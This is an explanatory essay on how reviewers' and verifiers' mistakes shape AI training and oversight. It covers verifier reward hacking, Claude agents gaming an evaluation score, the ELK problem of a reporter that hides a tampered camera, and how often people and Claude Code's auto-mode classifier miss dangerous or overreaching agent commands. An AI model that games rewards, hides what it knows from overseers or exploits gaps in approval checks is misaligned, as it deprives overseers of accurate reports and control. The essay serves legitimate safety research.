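The team can check whether the four reviewers or the fifth is right by running some of the disputed scripts on a copy of the project, since the votes alone can't settle it. If it picks 20 of the 50 at random and all 20 destroy backups, anyone who saw the results would expect the other 30 to be harmful too.

Dawid-Skene estimation would not. If the team fixes those 20 as harmful and reruns the method, it gives the remaining 30 only about a 2% chance of being harmful, because it still assumes that the four approvals are independent. Verified labels are much more useful if the team estimates error rates separately for each kind of request. The team would then learn to trust the fifth reviewer about scripts, though perhaps not about databases. This is also the best argument for sending some cases to specialists, who are valuable because they are right where the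 others are wrong, even if they are no more accurate overall.

Checking only disputed cases misses dangers that every reviewer approved, so a team has to check some of the unanimous approvals too. If 1 in 20 of these is harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one harmful case 99% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance is only 63%. Adding reviewers with independent errors also helps, but the studies of language-model judges found that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that automatic feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

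*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) states precisely how much outside evidence is enough for an agent whose observed reward may differ from its true reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a small lagoon to hit the same targets, collecting points but losing every race.

They first prove that the agent cannot learn the true reward if there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted. For any world in which each state has a true reward R between 0 and 1, there is a reversed world with true reward 1 − R and a different pattern of corruption, in which the agent observes exactly the same thing. A strategy that does well in one world does badly in the other, and the agent can't tell from its observations which world it is in. This is also why the scores of a panel of judges can't reveal an error that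 all of them share.

The problem becomes solvable if at most q sources can be corrupt. The agent can then learn a state's true reward from one source it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q ordinary sources, because most of those must be correct. Five reviewers are therefore enough if at most two can be wrong about the same request. The cleanup scripts fool four of the five, so the agent needs a safe source, such as a test run. Everitt and colleagues developed this result with faulty sensors in mind, and they suggest that human misjudgments probably need different assumptions. A reviewer brings a false belief to every request, while a bad sensor may mislead an agent only in some places.

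When no such evidence is available, they suggest that the agent optimize less hard. A quantilizing agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a cutoff, instead of going to the state with the highest one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06. An agent that always chose the state with the highest observed reward could miss almost all of the possible reward, because that state might be corrupt.

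### Modelling the reviewers' mistakes

A developer could also try to model reviewers' mistakes and correct for them, as the formula for h does. No such model will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small error in it can do.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in the assumed model of human behaviour affect systems that infer what people want from how they act. For tasks with continuous actions, they first construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but from whose actions the system infers a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

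With more natural behaviour, the errors stay in proportion. Let θ* be the true parameters of the reward, θ̃ the inferred ones, and D the average divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act. If the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the parameters, with a constant c measuring how strongly, then:

expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

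Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound. Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad. The players did not allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards how people really played, its estimate of the pad's location improved. They saw no sign of a small error in the model causing a disastrous error in the estimate.

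This is encouraging, but D is an average, and the game had only one number to infer. A predictor of harm has to learn about many kinds of request, and a model of the reviewers that is accurate on average can be very wrong about one kind, as it was for the developer who assumed m = 0.3 for the cleanup script. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality made inference much worse, while getting the kind right but its strength wrong was often good enough. By analogy, it may be more useful to know that reviewers judge scripts by their names than to know exactly how often they are wrong overall.

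### When the verdict is also the reward

So far, the predictor has learned from a fixed set of requests. In reinforcement learning, training on the reviewers' verdicts can make their mistakes more common.

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may compare the answer with a key, run a program's tests, or be another language model. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Researchers in this field call a wrong answer that earns a reward a false positive, and a right answer that doesn't a false negative. A false positive is the counterpart of an approved harmful request, so its rate plays the part of m, and the false negative rate plays the part of f. (Anthropic's figures for its classifier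 used the terms the other way round, because there a "positive" was a block.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that random errors affect training through the same slope as before, J = 1 − m − f. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their simplified account p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Random noise that leaves J above zero therefore slows learning down without changing where it ends up.

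In practice, training eventually stops, and a slower learner will have learned less by then. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares results from coding experiments by Rad and colleagues. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random noise a larger model could tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and scored it on 90 others with the correct tests. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 achieved without noise, and at 30% it was about two points lower.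 The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

Inverting the results of a whole group of answers exactly reverses the group's effect on training. If this happens with probability p, the average effect is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it is still in the right direction but 60% as strong. Inverting the results of individual answers seems to do more harm because it scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual results inverted and 0.891 with whole groups inverted.

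These experiments also drew new noise each time the model was given a problem, so a program that wrongly earned a reward once would usually fail the next time. Plesner and colleagues point out that this doesn't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They came closer to one when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, so this is only a hint about the cause.

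### Why false positives do more damage

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted specific mistakes in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested them on 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Planted mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
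| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Withholds reward from a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Withholds reward from right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When mistakes are random, neither false positives nor false negatives are clearly worse, and OLMo did better with false positives. When mistakes are systematic, the difference between the two is very large. When the verifier rejected right answers in a particular format, the models dropped the format and kept learning, because they were still rewarded only for right answers. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned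 to repeat words in a way that got past the language detector.

When a verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can earn the reward without being right. Once the model has learned to produce such answers, nearly every answer earns the reward. All the answers in a group then score the same, so none is above average and the model has nothing left to learn from. With the verifier that accepted answers within a tolerance, this had happened by about step 50 of 500.

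Whether the model merely stops improving or gets worse depends on what comes with the trigger. With "Certainly", it opened its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote a piece of code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger and A*(y) is how far answer y is above or below its group's average under the exact verifier, in standard deviations. They tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative C(t) led to collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions and its true reward fell to 0.02. Phrases with a positive C(t) usually led to a plateau. If a phrase was rarer and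 went with worse answers, as "let me verify" did, training tended to weed it out before the model could exploit it.

A verifier's initial error rate does not reliably predict how well training will go. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted slightly wrong answers in only one direction, either too high or too low, rewarded fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both. It still led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model's answers steadily in that direction.

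The experiment most relevant to confidently wrong reviewers varied how often wrong answers containing the trigger word "python" earned a reward. When they always did, the models collapsed. At 80%, the models learned much more slowly but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% they no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. A reviewer who always approves a hidden danger may therefore do far more damage in training than one who hesitates and catches it half the time.

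These were deliberately simple mistakes in a simple task, but models also exploit the mistakes of real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers that began like the start of a reasoning process. After a model was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

This doesn't always happen, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives that arise naturally when program tests are too weak. In three model families, training did not make them more common. The verifier still separated right from wrong on average, so J was above zero. But close to half of the reward that the weak tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks, and the average scores didn't show this.

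Occasional access to a correct verifier can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one on some training steps. One step in ten was enough to largely fix the runs that had stopped improving, but the "python" run still collapsed unless they used the exact verifier on every second step. Even then, in most cases, the model kept including the trigger while also learning to get the sum right.

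## Does a capable model copy its reviewers' mistakes or see past them?

Before a language model is trained on any reviewer's verdicts, it has learned enough about code to detect that a script called "cleanup" also empties the backup folder. If reviewers keep approving the script anyway, the model could learn to reject any code that does damage, or to reject only code whose damage a reviewer would notice. Both rules fit most of the verdicts, but only the second fits the approvals of this script. A model that follows the second rule gives the script a 92% chance of approval. That prediction is accurate, but it omits the damage to the backups, which the model can detect.

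### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to illustrate the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after a planned sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out plans whose videos they would like.

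Some plans produce a good video because they keep the diamond safe. Others produce one because a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. People watching the two videos can't tell them apart. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its computations. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that the system has but the people judging its plans lack.

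To find out what the predictor knows, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple plans, where people can tell what happened and label the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that could do well in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

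The two reporters give the same answers wherever people are right, so we can't tell from the labels which one the training has produced. Their answers differ once the thief's screen goes up, when the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The human simulator predicts approval, while someone who wants to predict harm would hope to get the direct translator.

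### Why a few wrong labels matter

So far the labels have been perfect. Now suppose (with invented numbers) that people label 10,000 questions and that a hidden screen fools them in 20. Training uses the same penalty as before, −log of the probability given to the label, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. A label that matches this answer adds 0.01 to the penalty, and one that doesn't adds 4.6. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, so its total penalty is about 101. The direct translator's is about 192, nearly twice as high, because it gives the true answer to the 20 questions (0.2%) that people got wrong.

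Only predictable errors have this effect. If the 20 wrong labels were misclicks, the human simulator couldn't have predicted them either, and both reporters would be penalized equally for them.

Training may also favour a reporter for reasons other than fit, such as simplicity. Suppose this gives the direct translator a 50-point advantage. Eleven labels from fooled reviewers are enough to cancel it. Collecting more data at the same error rate makes things worse, because the number of wrong labels grows while the advantage stays fixed.

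Christiano and colleagues don't regard wrong labels as the deepest difficulty, because training might produce the human simulator even if every label were correct. To reduce the damage from wrong labels, they suggest that developers could penalize an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, train a second model to point out how a label might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. All of this depends on someone recognizing the mistake once it is pointed out. That seems likely for a reviewer who hurried, but less so for one who holds a false belief and can't test it.

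### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed. In early 2022 their organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for further ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches it had already considered. The table gives some of the main remedies from both documents.

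| Remedy | Why it might favour the truth | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have people plan the tampering and label the results themselves | They know about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates an extremely careful person, who still misses attacks based on physics that nobody understands |
| Penalize complex reporters | Simulating a person takes a whole model of human thinking, while translating takes only a dictionary | If the predictor's concepts are foreign enough, the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
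| Penalize computing time | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | Simulating a person's reasoning may be cheap too |
| Penalize use of the later stages of the predictor's computation | The theft happens before the video shows its effects | A thief who rigs the camera first settles what people will believe before the theft takes place |
| Penalize large changes in the answers after small changes in the world | A screen that goes up slightly faster shouldn't change whether the diamond is there | The predictor may store facts like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
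| Reward answers that help a second AI system | The truth is useful information | The reporter can encode useful information in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check |

These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but they provide little evidence about how often an ordinary system would fail. Christiano and colleagues think even plain training on easy questions could plausibly produce an honest reporter, since the predictor has already computed what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. They also think the penalty on computing time could still work with a cleverly designed set of questions.

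### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to test this with existing models. They put a small language model in the place of the fallible reviewer. After training this teacher on correct labels, they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model, the student, on its answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

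recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 0, and one that sees past every mistake scores 1. In one test with images, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42%.

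On 22 language tasks, students from OpenAI's GPT-4 family recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from close to zero with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. This raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

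The students did worst at reward modeling, the task closest to approval prediction, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels for this task were human raters' choices between answers, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict those choices, including any mistaken ones, instead of copying the small model's mistakes.

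A student model can become more accurate than the teacher it learns from. Goel and colleagues give an example in which a student that is right 60% of the time learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and ends up at 75%. They attribute the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned things the other hasn't. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simplified mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher while relying on its own broader pretraining for harder ones that the teacher can't capture.

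In a more recent experiment, from April 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that a team of Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days. But the agents could choose methods by their measured scores because they had access to an evaluation server, which a developer whose reviewers all share a blind spot does not have. Anthropic also says the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

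### When the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern

Burns and colleagues also compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a set of science questions and let the teacher use only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and systematic mistakes with faulty verifiers.

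A more extreme test made the teacher's opinion trivial to copy by adding it to every question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the extra reward for confidence, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

The better results are weaker evidence about what happens when the teacher is a person. In the main experiments, the largest students copied their teachers' errors least, but a large model has had little practice at predicting a small model's errors. Human errors should be much easier for it to predict, because its pretraining data are full of human opinions. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main reasons their results may be too optimistic.

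*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops the point mathematically. A student inherits the parts of its teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. A developer might do better with a reviewer who makes more mistakes, if those mistakes follow no pattern that the student can learn.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study whether a student model can outperform a teacher that relies on misleading patterns. For example, a teacher that learns to tell cows from camels using photos in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts will partly rely on the background and make mistakes on cows in deserts. In a simplified model, they prove that a student with enough of the teacher's labels always outperforms the teacher if unusual backgrounds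 are equally common in the photos each learns from. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Reviewers of AI agents could be in a similar position to the teacher if they learned what danger looks like from one mix of requests and now judge another.

In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved results across ten pairs of models. However, their theory assumes a teacher that could learn the task but has seen too few examples. A reviewer with a false belief may not improve with more examples. If the student has already copied that belief confidently, the retraining would keep the examples that taught it the belief.

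### Reading the answer inside the model

Even if a model's output repeats its reviewers' mistake, its internal state may contain the right answer. Researchers look for this answer with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 models for which they knew both the truth and the labeler's mistake. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he thinks a region's largest city is its capital. The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts only and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned only to predict the model's answer would have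 reproduced Bob's errors.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly gave Alice's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. It scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers, so it recovered 75% of the gap. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, flagged Bob's hard ones by their unusual activations with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

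These results are encouraging but depend on several choices. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output, including its mistakes, so a developer has to pick the right layer. Probes trained without labels did worse, and on one model their recovery fell to roughly zero when the wording of the questions varied. The most important limit is that the researchers had trained every model on the correct answers under Alice's name. A model trained on reviewers who all approve the cleanup script gets no such correct answers, so if it represents the truth at all, it learned to do so only in pretraining.

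*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods under less favourable conditions. The methods had no correct labels for the task itself, and at most some for a much easier one. Given public political statements and a prompt about factual accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because that feature was more prominent in the model. Performance on mathematics problems also dropped when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Other tests used training sets in which nearly all the examples were harmless, as they would be for an agent's commands, or training sets that included questions without a factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used versions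 of Llama 3.1, which are far behind current models, but better models may not remove the problem, because what a reviewer would believe could itself be the most prominent feature.

Other researchers look for knowledge that a model withholds. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out. A secret word is a much simpler target than a judgment about harm, because the model may not have a single representation of harm that matches what people mean by it.

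### What tips the balance

In the vault example, the human simulator gains more from reviewers' errors when those errors are regular. If a hidden screen fools reviewers every time, each such label favours the simulator by 4.6 points, and eleven of them cancel a 50-point head start. If the screen fools them half the time, the simulator can do no better than give each answer a 50% probability. Its advantage then drops to 1.6 points per label, and it needs 31 labels to catch up.

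The size of the head start depends largely on what the model already knows. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers pretended to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, then used a method without labels to pick the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Much of what makes an agent's action dangerous also depends on local facts. Pretraining can teach a model what a deletion command does, but not that one company's shared drive has stopped keeping deleted files, so the model can't correct reviewers who get that fact wrong.

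The length of training matters because a student that simply fits its teacher's labels would, with unlimited data, eventually copy them perfectly. When the student was much larger than the teacher, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels. Stopping when the student agreed most with its teacher lost 10 of those points, so a developer who can check progress only against reviewers' verdicts is likely to train for too long. Even a small set of cases with verified outcomes would help show when to stop.

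## How much danger do people miss when they approve an AI agent's actions?

Coding agents collect very large numbers of reviewers' verdicts. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code shows the user the action and waits for approval before it changes a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

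A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The rate would be the same if 3% of the commands were dangerous and users rejected only those. The rise from 93% may have happened because the agent improved, because users stopped reading, or both.

Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, but people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure danger either.

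Many users have arranged not to be asked at all. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run automatically. Many of these rules cover every Python script, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

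People don't always judge whether an action is safe before they approve it. Of 16 people screened for a study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

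### One planted command per tester

Measuring how much danger people miss requires knowing which commands are dangerous, so Anthropic planted them in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated approver, on the same commands.

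| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 937 commands, and adding the testers' vetoes would have raised the total to 943. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

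Testers were also less likely to block dangerous commands that came late in a session. Their block rate was about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

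With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two points, so the setting matters more than chance. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than the owner of a real project, though knowing they were under evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that did better, and a classifier with written rules against clearly dangerous commands is well suited to catching them. A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The best figure for false alarms is the 0.4% of ordinary actions that auto mode blocked in Anthropic's earlier tests.

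The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the main result believable. He agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely stopped attacks that hijack an agent through planted instructions.

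### Why the clicks would make poor labels

Suppose a developer trained a predictor on users' clicks to approve or reject commands. Users reject 3% of commands overall, so if dangerous commands are rare, they reject close to 3% of harmless ones. If they also catch dangerous commands as often as the testers did, the predictor would predict an 86% chance of approval for a command that is certain to be dangerous, compared with 97% for a harmless one.

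If users were as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, the scores would be 95% and 97%, so a harmless command that people find slightly annoying could easily look more dangerous than one that wipes a disk.

Most of the rejected commands would also be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Then 100,000 prompts would include 100 dangerous commands, and users would reject about 14 of them. Users would reject about 3,000 commands in total, so fewer than one rejection in 200 would be of a dangerous command. The predictor would mainly learn why people reject safe commands.

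Using reviewers' approvals as rewards could make the reviewers worse at their job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer quickly approves a fluent explanation and training counts the approval as a success. The agent would learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the overseer's judgment. They base this argument on research on automation and haven't measured the loop.

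### How much the catch rate depends on the setting

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates than 13.6%.

| Reviewers | How common the bad actions were | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% |
| 20 volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The second row comes from the study by Hossain and colleagues in which some volunteers saw where a file had come from. The third comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In both, bad actions were common enough that an attentive person would soon start looking for them. Yan's sessions also averaged only about 11 minutes and described each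 action in plain language. In daily work, danger is rare and the prompts keep coming, so the testers' situation was closer to a developer's in this respect.

Studies also define a miss differently. Yan counted any action that went beyond the assigned task, whether or not it did damage. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan therefore distinguishes whether the task authorized an action from whether the person wanted it.

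Giving reviewers more to read helps, but it takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the display that traced a file's history. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours. Approval of harmless requests also fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, though with so few participants this could be due to chance.

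Field data suggest that scrutiny fades over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the period, and the study didn't directly measure code quality. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly justified.

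Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal the harm.

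Reviewers may not notice when their checking falls short, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but no one ran the check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore do little to identify their bad verdicts.

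### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions run unchecked, including file reads and searches, which change nothing, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can later inspect and undo. It sends other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

Anthropic built this classifier by giving a general language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) written criteria, not by training it on users' clicks. The criteria include more than twenty rules about what to block and a list of exceptions. Anthropic instructs the model to judge an action by its real-world effect instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the model has to judge what the script does, even if the command that starts it looks harmless.

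The classifier separately checks whether the user authorized the action. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands. It excludes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

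In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier wrongly treated an earlier remark, or the approval of a similar action, as permission. Better danger detection would not fix that. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. So even an approver that was never trained on users' approval clicks can repeat some of users' mistakes, if it treats a careless approval early in a session as permission later on.

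The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose what information to give it. The set also leaves out any dangers that nobody noticed.

Outside tests on harder cases found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose limits were not, and looked at 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. But even among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose.

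Auto mode also often misses danger that the command doesn't reveal. Wu and colleagues tested it on their tasks with hidden harm, using an OpenAI model as the classifier, and harm occurred in 62.7% of them. When they replaced the classifier with Caper, their system that judges commands by their observed effects, harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and judging model. In one case, a user asked the agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. The 89% in the tester study therefore applies to danger that a careful reader could see in the prompt.

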